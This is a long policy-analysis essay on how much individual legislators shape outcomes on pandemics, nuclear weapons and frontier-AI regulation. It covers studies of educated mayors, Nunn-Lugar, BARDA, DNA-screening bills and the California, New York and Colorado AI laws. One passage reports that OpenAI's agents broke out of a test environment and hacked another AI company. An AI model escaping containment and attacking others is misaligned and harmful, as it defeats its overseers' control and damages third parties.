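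Some published effects are hard to believe. Gelman (2020), in *No, I don’t believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that*, discusses a statistically significant finding that narrowly winning an election adds five to ten years to US governors' lives. The Italian result is more plausible and comes from a much larger sample than the Brazilian one, but the true effect of graduate mayors is probably well below 65%.

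### What a degree stands for

Even a very large study of this kind could not isolate the effect of education. Marshall (2024), in *Can Close Election Regression Discontinuity Designs Identify Effects of Winning Politician Characteristics?*, gives two reasons, the simpler of which is that graduates differ from non-graduates in other ways, such as their policy views. Those differences remain even if chance decides which candidate wins a close race.

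The other reason would apply even if universities admitted people at random. Suppose a degree adds 5 percentage points to a candidate's vote. A non-graduate who ties with a graduate must have some other advantage worth 5 points. The comparison will understate the value of a degree if that advantage is long experience of running the town, and experience saves lives in a pandemic. It will overstate the value if he caught up by promising to keep the bars open. Marshall calls these offsetting traits compensating differentials. He reviewed 126 published studies and found no mention of them in 118.

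Mattioli and colleagues treat a degree as a sign of a whole set of traits. They repeated their analysis without races in which the candidates also differed in gender, then in age, experience, ideology or populism, and the effect persisted each time. They couldn't do the same for traits that nobody recorded, such as diligence or calm under pressure.

Voters and donors have to choose between actual people, so the whole set of traits may be what matters to them. The Italian study can suggest that electing graduates is a good idea even if university taught them nothing useful. It can't show whether teaching a politician about pandemics would save lives. Testing that requires experiments that give politicians new evidence.

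### Studies that find no benefit from education

A much larger Brazilian study, *The Effects of Educated Leaders on Policy and Politics* (Bastos and Sánchez, 2024), found that educated mayors did no better than others in ordinary times. It used 3,480 races from the 2000 and 2004 elections in which one of the top two candidates had a degree. But mayors with degrees spent a larger share of the budget on planning and a smaller share on transport, and there is some evidence that their towns had smaller school classes and better-qualified teachers.

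But these choices did not lead to better results overall. Local economic growth was lower in the final year of a graduate's term, and more young children had diarrhoea. Bastos and Sánchez tested many outcomes, so a few of the bad results could be due to chance. So could some of the good results they found for particular groups, such as less malnutrition under young graduates. Graduates were also no more likely to win re-election.

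Bastos and Sánchez explain the lack of benefit in much the same way as Marshall. Candidates who tie are about equally attractive to voters, so a non-graduate in a close race probably has skills from elsewhere that are as useful as a degree. Their results therefore suggest that a party would gain little by choosing a graduate over an equally popular candidate without a degree, but they don't show that education is useless.

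Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu reached a similar conclusion in *What Good Is a College Degree?* (2016). An earlier study had found that economic growth slowed when an educated national leader died in office. According to *How Do the Educated Govern?* (2023), Carnes and Lupu reanalysed that study's data with a broader set of outcomes and found no advantage for educated leaders. They also found none among Brazilian mayors or members of the US Congress who had won close elections. The congressional result is particularly relevant here because it concerns legislators.

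*How Do the Educated Govern?* examines Spanish towns between 2003 and 2011. Towns where parties with more educated councillors narrowly won did no better on unemployment, population growth or budget deficits, but their governments spent less on infrastructure and other investment. Education seems to have affected what these politicians wanted more than how well they governed.

These studies don't directly contradict the Italian one, because they cover ordinary times. A degree may help a mayor cope with an unfamiliar emergency but make little difference to road repairs. But the Italian effect comes from only one wave of one pandemic, and would be more convincing if researchers found it in another country with a similarly large sample.

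### From mayors to legislators

An Italian mayor can issue decrees, appoints the committee that helps run the town, and normally has allies in at least 60% of the council's seats. If she understands that a virus is spreading, she can act the same day. A legislator who understands the same thing has to convince a committee chair, party leaders and a majority of colleagues. Even if knowledge improved a legislator's judgment as much as a mayor's, we should expect the legislator's knowledge to have a much smaller effect on deaths.

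Legislators also usually have more time than the Italian mayors did. The mayors had to decide within days, when little advice was available, so they had to rely on their own judgement. A member of Congress who is writing a bill on disease surveillance can spend months consulting epidemiologists. That makes the member's own knowledge less important, at least if the member seeks advice.

There is little evidence on how legislators affect outcomes. Bastos and Sánchez cite Lahoti and Sahoo (2020), who found that educated members of Indian state assemblies improved education in their constituencies, but only in the more developed states. A legislator may need a capable local administration before her abilities make a difference.

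Thomas Fujiwara (2015) shows that changing who sits in a legislature can improve health. Brazil introduced electronic voting in stages in the 1990s. The old paper ballots were hard to fill in, and mistakes had invalidated many votes from less educated people. Mattioli and colleagues summarize the study as showing that the new machines favoured legislators who prioritised health policy, and that infant health improved. Fujiwara found more prenatal visits and fewer underweight births among less educated mothers, but no such gains among more educated ones.

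The new voting machines affected whole state legislatures at once, so we can't work out what any one member contributed. Politicians already in office may also have changed their policies to please the new voters. The new legislators seem to have stood out because they cared about health care for the poor, and the result doesn't depend on their knowing more about medicine.

### Priorities or expertise?

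Carrick Flynn's supporters argued about this during his campaign, in the comments on kuhanj's appeal for volunteers on a forum for effective altruists. A critic from Oregon pointed out that Dr Harder, another candidate in the primary, was an experienced doctor who had run the Oregon Medical Board, and asked how much better than her Flynn would be on pandemics.

One supporter replied that a member's priorities matter more than expertise. A member can hire or consult experts, but must personally decide what to fight for in negotiations and what to give up. The supporter said that Congress had recently cut money for pandemic prevention despite lobbying against the cut, and that it doesn't take much expertise to see that as a mistake. The supporter had looked at the websites of Harder and two other rivals and found no mention of preventing pandemics.

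Research on British MPs gives this view some support. Weinberg surveyed 106 MPs for *The Personal Side of Politics* and found that their basic values helped predict how they voted, which written questions they asked and which motions they signed. Goodwin found no link between scientific training and votes. The two studies covered different behaviour and different MPs, so they don't directly test whether values matter more than expertise.

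Expertise and priorities also make each other more valuable. Suppose Adams, the legislator in the earlier examples, can ask her party's leaders for one thing during budget talks, and they agree to such requests 20% of the time. A programme to monitor sewage would save 1,000 lives if a non-expert member oversaw its design, and 1,500 if an expert did. If Adams makes pandemics a priority, there is a 60% chance that she will use her request on the programme. If she doesn't, the chance is 5%. The expected number of lives saved is then:

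| | Not an expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics are not a priority | 10 | 15 |
| Pandemics are a priority | 120 | 180 |

In this invented example, expertise lets Adams save 60 more lives if she already cares about pandemics, but only 5 more if she doesn't. Given these numbers, a donor should much prefer a committed non-expert to an indifferent expert. The preference would be weaker if good advisers were hard to hire, because the non-expert's programme would then save fewer lives.

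When experts disagree, a member who can't follow their arguments may choose the wrong adviser, or one who tells her what she wants to hear. This is a bigger problem for AI, where specialists disagree about which rules would make the technology safer, than for sewage monitoring, which hardly anyone considers dangerous. A committed member who backs a harmful AI bill could do more damage than one who ignores the subject. Expertise should therefore count for more in a candidate who wants to regulate AI than in one who wants to fund vaccine stockpiles.

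A candidate's expertise can also be evidence of their priorities. Any candidate can add a paragraph about pandemics to a website, but few people would spend years working on the subject unless they cared about it. A donor can check a candidate's career more easily than the sincerity of a promise. But the career has to be in the relevant field, because a general scientific background is a poor guide to what a politician will champion. Ledgerwood (2020), writing for the LSE, interviewed former MPs and found that a scientific background did not determine which of them championed science.

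## Have individual legislators changed policy on nuclear weapons and pandemics?

A few members of Congress have sponsored important laws on nuclear weapons or pandemics. To judge how much credit each deserves, we need to know what they did, what office they held and who else was pushing for the same thing. We also need to estimate what would probably have happened without them, which is always partly a guess.

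### Brien McMahon and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Andrew May in the House and Edwin Johnson in the Senate introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a new commission. The War Department had drafted it, according to the Nuclear Museum, and the vast majority of the scientists who had worked on the bomb opposed it. The commissioners would have worked part-time and could have included serving military officers. The scientists expected the army to end up controlling their research, and many went to Washington to lobby against the bill.

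Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, had been in the Senate for less than a year when he became chair of its special committee on atomic energy. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, first tried to set up a joint committee of both chambers and failed. McMahon then persuaded the Senate to create its own committee, and by custom the senator who proposed such a committee became its chair.

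The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, and heard the scientists at length. In December McMahon introduced a rival bill with full-time civilian commissioners, who would also have custody of the weapons. Two government lawyers, James Newman and Byron Miller, wrote most of it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, objected to civilian custody and to what he saw as weak security. President Truman had already stopped supporting the May–Johnson bill. In a letter to McMahon, Truman (1946) pressed for a law as soon as possible, and he signed the Atomic Energy Act that August.

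By then senators had changed the bill a good deal. Alarmed by news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, they gave the military what EBSCO describes as ample influence over weapons development.

Even without McMahon, Congress would probably have rejected the May–Johnson bill or amended it heavily, because Truman's advisers, the scientists and Vandenberg all had doubts about it. McMahon had more effect on the bill that replaced it. A committee led by Johnson would have been very unlikely to start from a draft that reflected the scientists' views, and the military would probably have got more seats and more influence.

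It is less clear that this made nuclear war less likely. Within about a decade the armed forces had custody of most of the weapons anyway, and in 1949 McMahon urged Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. The act also stopped the United States from sharing atomic information with Britain, which then built a bomb on its own. McMahon had not known that Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed during the war to share this information. He reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that if he had known, there would have been no such act.

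### Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. The coup failed, but the country was breaking up with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Les Aspin chaired its House counterpart. That November they added $1 billion of aid to the annual defence authorization while negotiating its final text. The money was meant to help dismantle weapons and prevent hunger over the winter.

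Nunn withdrew the plan after about a week. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* reported that conservative Republicans attacked it first, but that Nunn and Aspin also met resistance in their own party. Democratic leaders were accusing President Bush of neglecting problems at home, and Harris Wofford had just won a Senate seat in Pennsylvania on that theme. Nunn and Aspin failed even though they controlled a must-pass bill and were as well placed as any two members could be.

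Nunn tried again within days, joining Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, and David Boren, who chaired the Intelligence Committee. Their new proposal focused on weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’* described the senators promoting it alongside a new Harvard study, which warned that the weapons could be dispersed within or beyond Soviet borders. The Senate approved the proposal 86 to 8. The Cato Institute, which later attacked the programme as wasteful and dangerous, conceded that even the firmest opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of the emergency effort.

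The three senators attached their amendment to a bill implementing a treaty on conventional forces, according to the U.S. Department of War. The final text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let the president transfer up to $400 million that Congress had already given the Pentagon. Transferring existing money was easier to accept than new spending. Still, the Bush administration was unenthusiastic and used little of the money in the first year.

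Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroy over 900 intercontinental missiles, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent all the warheads on their territory to Russia by the end of 1996.

Nunn and Lugar can't take credit for all of that. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed an arms treaty in July 1991 that required large cuts, and Russia could not afford to maintain everything it had inherited. Critics also argued that American money for dismantling old weapons left Russia with more to spend on new ones. The two senators also had help. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* found that the Harvard study, funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, played a significant role in convincing both senators and their colleagues that the matter was urgent.

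Without Nunn and Lugar, Congress would probably have passed something similar in 1992, when it approved a larger package of aid to the former Soviet republics. They may therefore only have brought the first law forward by some months, during the most dangerous part of the break-up. They also defended the programme's budget for years afterwards. Lugar did so until he left the Senate in 2013, and another senator in his seat would have been much less likely to do this for so long.

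### Bill Frist and Edward Kennedy, before and after the anthrax letters

Bill Frist, a Tennessee Republican and heart surgeon, chaired the Senate's public health subcommittee. Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts, who had served in the Senate for nearly four decades, was the senior Democrat on the full health committee. In 2000 they got Congress to pass the Public Health Threats and Emergencies Act, which authorized the federal government to help state and local health departments detect and respond to outbreaks and biological attacks. Few other members were interested, and Congress provided little of the money the act authorized.

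In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to news organizations and two senators, killing five people. Frist and Kennedy, by then the chairman of the health committee, quickly produced a bigger bill, and Billy Tauzin led a similar effort in the House. These efforts led to the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, whose final version passed the House by 425 votes to 1 and the Senate by 98 to 0. The act expanded the national stockpile of medicines, gave grants to states and hospitals, and required laboratories that held dangerous pathogens to register with the government. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from about $300 million in 2001 to about $3 billion in 2002.

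Congress would almost certainly have passed a bioterrorism law in 2002 even without Frist and Kennedy. But they could offer colleagues a text based on their earlier work, so the law probably came sooner and was better designed as a result. They deserve more of the credit for the 2000 act, which might not have existed without them, but it did much less because it had so little funding.

### Richard Burr and BARDA

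Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, entered the Senate in 2005 after ten years in the House. He chaired a new subcommittee on bioterrorism and public health preparedness, and hired Robert Kadlec, an air force doctor and biodefence specialist, to run its staff. That year Hurricane Katrina exposed failures in the federal emergency response, and governments were worried about bird flu.

Burr's subcommittee worked on a gap in Project BioShield, a 2004 law under which the government promised to buy vaccines and drugs against biological weapons once companies had nearly finished developing them. Small companies often ran out of money before then. Burr proposed an agency that could fund them during development. His first bill would have exempted the agency from the open-records law, and he had to narrow that exemption after critics objected.

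The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act passed in December 2006 with Kennedy's support. It created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which Anna Eshoo and Mike Rogers had also proposed in the House. It also created the post of assistant secretary for preparedness and response. ASPR, the office that grew out of that post, says in *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) that the act brought many of the reforms made after September 11 into one framework.

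When Covid-19 arrived, BARDA was already paying companies to develop treatments and vaccines, and Kadlec was the assistant secretary in charge of it. In the spring of 2020 BARDA committed $456 million to Johnson & Johnson's vaccine and up to $483 million to Moderna's. It then became the main civilian partner in Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme.

There would have been Covid-19 vaccines even without BARDA. Pfizer and BioNTech developed theirs without its development money, though they had a large federal order for doses. Government scientists had helped to design Moderna's. In an emergency the White House could also have worked through the Pentagon. So BARDA mainly saved time, because it already had the staff, the legal powers and some of the contracts. In January 2021 Covid-19 was killing more than 3,000 Americans a day, so bringing vaccines forward by even a few weeks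 could have saved many thousands of lives.

Burr's own share is smaller still. In 2004 he had beaten Erskine Bowles, a former White House chief of staff. If Bowles had won, another Republican would have chaired the subcommittee, and Eshoo and Rogers would still have had their bill. If having BARDA saved 20,000 lives, and Congress had a 70% chance of creating something similar before 2020 without Burr, his effect would be 0.30 × 20,000, or 6,000 expected lives. The 20,000 and the 70% are invented, but even if the true effect were 600 lives, few members of Congress could match it.

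### Rob Portman and Gary Peters's risk assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Portman and Peters got into the defence authorization of December 2022, is the American law that most directly addresses catastrophic risk as a whole. It requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess the danger over the next 30 years from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden changes in climate and emerging technologies such as AI. The department must repeat the assessment at least every ten years. It must also plan how the government would meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe.

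The main public result so far is an October 2024 report by the research organization RAND. RAND concluded that the risks from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI were rising or could rise over the coming decade, while those from asteroids and supervolcanoes were stable. The report is a useful reference, but no agency has to change what it does because of it.

No other members seem to have been working on a similar bill, so Portman and Peters's bill would probably not have passed without them. But they got it through by asking only for an assessment and a plan. Someone in Congress would still have to turn the findings into spending or rules. Portman retired a few weeks after the law passed, and Peters did not run again in 2026.

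### The $65 billion plan

The White House's version of the plan that Carrick Flynn helped draft would have run for seven to ten years and put more than $24 billion into vaccines. One goal was to be able to make enough vaccine for everyone in the country within 130 days of recognizing a new threat. The White House asked Congress to include an initial $15 billion in the reconciliation bill that became Build Back Better.

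The version that passed the House in November 2021 included about $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness combined. After Joe Manchin rejected the bill, Democrats left this money out of the smaller one he later accepted. In his March 2022 budget, the president requested $88 billion over five years, more than the original plan, but Congress did not approve that either. Congress did raise BARDA's regular annual budget by about $200 million that December, to $950 million.

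Pandemic preparedness had powerful supporters in the Senate. Patty Murray, who chaired the health committee, and Burr, by then its senior Republican, wrote the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which passed in December 2022. It reorganized several agencies and created a White House office for pandemic policy. Murray and Burr got almost everything except the money, so if the lack of a champion was to blame, as Flynn's supporters said, Congress lacked one who would put pandemic funding ahead of other spending.

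Budget timing partly explains the failure. The White House published the plan five months after the president's 2022 budget request, too late for the request to include it. But Congress could still fund the plan through reconciliation, and the president's 2023 request did include the money.

The filibuster is a weaker explanation for the first defeat, because it does not apply to reconciliation bills. Democrats dropped the money when they had to fit their priorities into a total that Manchin would accept. The filibuster mattered more for the later request.

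Polarization over Covid-19 also got worse during 2022. That March, House leaders dropped $15.6 billion in Covid-19 funding after members of their own party objected to paying for it with unspent aid taken back from the states. Senators from both parties then agreed on $10 billion, but Republicans would not let it proceed without a vote on border policy. A plan for a future pandemic was unlikely to fare better than funding for vaccines and treatments people needed that year.

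The most likely explanation for the outcome in 2021 is that pandemic money had to compete with child care, health insurance and climate policy for a limited total, and no legislator whose vote the leaders needed made it a condition of their support. That partly supports Flynn's side. If Manchin or Kyrsten Sinema had insisted on $10 billion for pandemic prevention, it would probably have been in the Inflation Reduction Act. It is much harder to see how a first-term representative could have got it included, and Flynn would have taken office too late to try.

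### Renewing the preparedness law

The 2006 act needs periodic renewal. Congress renewed it late in both 2013 and 2019, with Burr closely involved. He left the Senate in January 2023, and the act's core authorities expired that year. Most of the programmes continue because Congress still funds them, but some legal powers have lapsed and companies that make vaccines for the government can't plan as far ahead.

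The law lapsed after its champion had gone, but that may not have been the cause. Members also disagreed about whether to add measures on drug shortages, and a renewal nearly passed in December 2024. Leaders of both parties had put it into a year-end spending bill, but Republicans removed most of the health provisions after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the bill as a whole.

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House health subcommittee, and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and a doctor, introduced a new version of the bill on 24 November 2026. Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026) says she has worked on the subject since 2020, when she launched a bipartisan Pandemic Preparedness Caucus. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, so Trahan will probably have to introduce it again. The law has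 been overdue for three years, although it has supporters in both parties and a caucus devoted to the subject.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can order DNA by post, and a malicious buyer might use it to build a dangerous virus. Responsible suppliers compare each order with known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. The federal government published its first guidance, which was voluntary, in 2010.

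Many of the suppliers want Congress to require screening. Jason Gammack, who runs one of them, complains in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that companies that skip the checks can take orders away from those that do them. Flynn's supporters expected a determined member of Congress to do well on this kind of subject, since the affected industry is asking for regulation.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) lists 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Several of these actions are bills. In July 2023 John Hickenlooper and Ted Budd introduced one in the Senate, and Anna Eshoo and Ed Markey introduced another in both chambers. Yadira Caraveo and Rich McCormick followed in 2024 with a narrower bill on technical standards. In January 2026 Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced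 the first bipartisan bill to require screening by private companies, and a House bill on screening followed in August. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026.

Caraveo lost her seat in November 2024, and Andrea Salinas, who had beaten Flynn two years earlier, took over her bill with McCormick. It passed the House on 20 July 2026 and went to the Senate Commerce Committee the next day. The Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026) has speeches by only two House members, both in favour, and no recorded vote. The bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to improve screening methods, but would not require anyone to screen. It would set aside $5 million a year for NIST's work from money already authorized for the agency.

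The person who beat Flynn has taken a biosecurity bill further than most members take any bill. She told the House that Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, has operations in her district, which gives any representative from there a reason to take an interest. Flynn would probably have pushed for a stronger bill. But the Cotton–Klobuchar bill, which would impose binding rules, is still in committee even though Cotton is the Senate's third-ranking Republican, according to the Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026). As a House Democrat in the minority, Flynn would have had a harder time advancing a bill like that.

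The White House has done more than Congress. On 5 November 2026 it issued a policy that will require anyone with federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the rules take full effect in October 2027, carry penalties, and do not cover privately funded buyers. A later president could also withdraw the rules, and NIST can do its part only if it has the money. Salinas's bill would help with NIST's funding, and the Cotton–Klobuchar bill would help with the gap in coverage and the risk of withdrawal.

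A member of Congress who got compulsory screening into law would also affect other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep them as customers. Mehta and Hopkins blame the delay on general gridlock and on disputes over which committees and agencies should be in charge, rather than on opposition to the idea. State legislators, including Alex Bores in New York and Marc Berman in California, have also introduced screening bills.

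### Why the successful cases can mislead

People write histories of laws that passed, so anyone who picks cases from those histories will find many effective champions and few ineffective ones. The DNA bills are a fairer sample because Mehta and Hopkins set out to list policy actions whether or not they succeeded. Members of both parties have tried to pass such bills for more than three years, with the industry largely in support, but only one has passed either chamber.

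Accounts of a success also tend to credit only a few people. Graham Allison of Harvard, in a recollection quoted by Russia Matters, credits Nunn and Lugar with both recognizing the danger and devising the response. Nunn's earlier, failed attempt had much the same purpose and used a more obvious legislative vehicle. If Congress had adjourned two weeks earlier, he might be an example of how little even a committee chair can do.

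The offices these members held matter at least as much. McMahon, Nunn, Frist, Kennedy, Burr and Peters each chaired a relevant committee or subcommittee when they passed at least one of their laws, while Lugar and Portman were senior members who worked with a chair. None of them was an ordinary first-term representative. McMahon and Burr are the most encouraging cases for a newcomer because they took charge of new committees, and nobody has seniority yet on a subject that has no established committee. But both were senators, and Burr had already spent a decade in Congress.

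Most of the large laws also followed a shock: Hiroshima, the Soviet coup, the anthrax letters, or Katrina and bird flu. A shock makes success more likely for any legislator, including whoever would otherwise have held the seat. Suppose that in quiet times a preparedness law has a 5% chance of passing with a champion in the seat and a 1% chance without one. After an attack, the chances might be 95% and 90%. The champion adds about the same in both cases, 4 and 5 percentage points, but will nearly always look like a failure in the first and a success in the second.

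A legislator who champions an issue may still have a large effect on what the law contains, because Congress acts quickly after a shock and tends to use whatever text is ready. Frist and Kennedy had spent the years before the shock preparing such a text. A member who does the same for the next pandemic may retire before it comes, having produced only a bill that died in committee.

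## What have individual legislators changed on advanced AI?

Congress has not set safety rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois have, and people associate the California and New York laws with one legislator each. Colorado's best-known AI law aims instead to prevent discrimination, but one of its sponsors will also enter Congress in January 2027. The California, New York and Colorado laws all ended up much weaker than their authors had wanted.

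### Scott Wiener's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the California Senate, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes an early version covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to certify, under penalty of perjury, whether it could rule out that the model would help cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage. A developer that couldn't rule this out would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have started training. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates, and fines could have reached 30% of the cost of developing the model.

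In August Wiener gave up some of this to meet objections from AI companies and people who work on openly released models. The amendments removed the new office and the threat of perjury, and allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or an imminent danger, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* links the changes to proposals from Anthropic, a company the bill would have covered.

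The bill still required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The Assembly passed it by 41 votes to 9 (Ghaffary, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill picked out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it has not done so for more than 40 years.

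### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended making companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and he added many of the group's recommendations to it. The Senate, which had passed the smaller bill 37–0, passed the final version 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

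The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) sets out the duties that survived. They apply mainly to developers that train models above the same computing threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as events that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if a threat is imminent. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

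Wiener tried to keep the audits, but did not try again to require shutdown mechanisms or ban the release of dangerous models. A draft reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2030. The Assembly Appropriations Committee struck this clause on 29 August and raised the threshold for a covered developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to its *Preliminary Results* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Wiener later predicted audits could return under California's next governor. His prediction suggests that he saw Newsom as the main obstacle.

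SB 53 therefore mostly holds companies to plans they write themselves, and a company might comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. California relied on older laws in its first big case about a loss of control over AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. The state sued OpenAI that November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Its two claims concern unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so it could probably have sued without SB 53.

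If Wiener had not sponsored SB 53, the three advocacy groups behind it would probably have found another legislator, since the governor's experts had recommended much of its content. But Newsom convened those experts because of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which failed. Hardly any legislator had proposed such rules in early 2024, and few would have pushed them so far against some of the richest companies in their state. Wiener therefore probably had his largest effect through SB 1047. Without it, California might well have passed a disclosure law anyway, but a year or more later.

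### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

Alex Bores in the New York Assembly and Andrew Gounardes in the state Senate got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Their version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026). That version required these developers to write and publish safety plans, and banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

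Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after legislative leaders had promised to amend it. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that the agreed changes included a $500 million revenue threshold and a new oversight office. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles California's, but Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* notes that New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and lets the new office write further rules.

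The amendment also broadened the law in one way, by covering risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, where the earlier text had required 100.

Hochul made most of the cuts to the bill, using California's SB 53 as her model. New York might therefore have copied California even if Bores had never held office, particularly since Gounardes was already sponsoring the bill in the other chamber. Illinois passed its own law without either of them. The clearest differences Bores made are the 72-hour deadline, which was in his bill, and perhaps the new office, which came out of the negotiations over it.

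### Manny Rutinel and the Colorado AI Act

Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, sponsored both the state's 2024 AI law and its replacement, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Manny Rutinel, who won a US House seat in November 2026, was one of the first bill's two main sponsors in the Colorado House, which he had joined only months earlier. NDTV Profit gives him too much credit by describing him as the architect of Colorado's AI law.

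The 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required companies to assess the effects of these systems regularly and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite worrying about its impact on the industry, according to Colorado Politics' *AI’s rapid growth spurs regulatory reaction in Colorado* (2026). In 2025 the legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026. Then Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and a federal judge paused enforcement.

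The act never took effect. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a law that requires companies to tell people when AI contributes to an important decision about them. People who get an unfavourable decision can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. Rodriguez said 98% of the new bill came from a working group that Polis appointed, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the replacement dropped many safety and testing requirements. The bill passed the two chambers by 34–1 and 57–6.

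Rodriguez would almost certainly have found another House sponsor if Rutinel had not been there, so Rutinel probably had little effect on whether the act passed. The act also had little to do with catastrophic risk, but it shows how far companies, lawsuits and a reluctant governor can push back a law after it passes.

### Why a state legislator may have more influence

State chambers are small. California's Senate has 40 members and Colorado's has 35, so one determined senator can talk to every colleague. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship in all three states, and none has a 60-vote rule. The industry group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About 12% passed, compared with roughly 4% of all bills in Congress, although many of the 131 were narrow.

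A state's rules on how companies develop AI can also affect people far outside it. When a company publishes a safety plan to comply with California law, anyone can read it. Companies normally train one model for the whole country, so they have little reason to test it more carefully for one state than for another. California has particular power because most of the leading companies are there (32 of the world's top 50, according to Newsom's veto message). Laws on how businesses use AI, like Colorado's, have less effect outside the state, because an employer can notify job applicants in Denver without notifying those in Dallas.

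But one-party control doesn't remove the governor's veto, and all three governors were Democrats who wanted weaker rules than the sponsors did. Companies can also put pressure on a governor. One technology company that moved from Colorado to Florida had cited the 2024 act as a concern. In California, AI investment has helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, so the state with the most power over the industry also has a lot to lose from driving it away.

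The same limits apply in Republican states. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, withdrew a bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports. He intends to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

### Marsha Blackburn and the moratorium on state AI laws

Congress can also override state laws with a national one, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill with a clause barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

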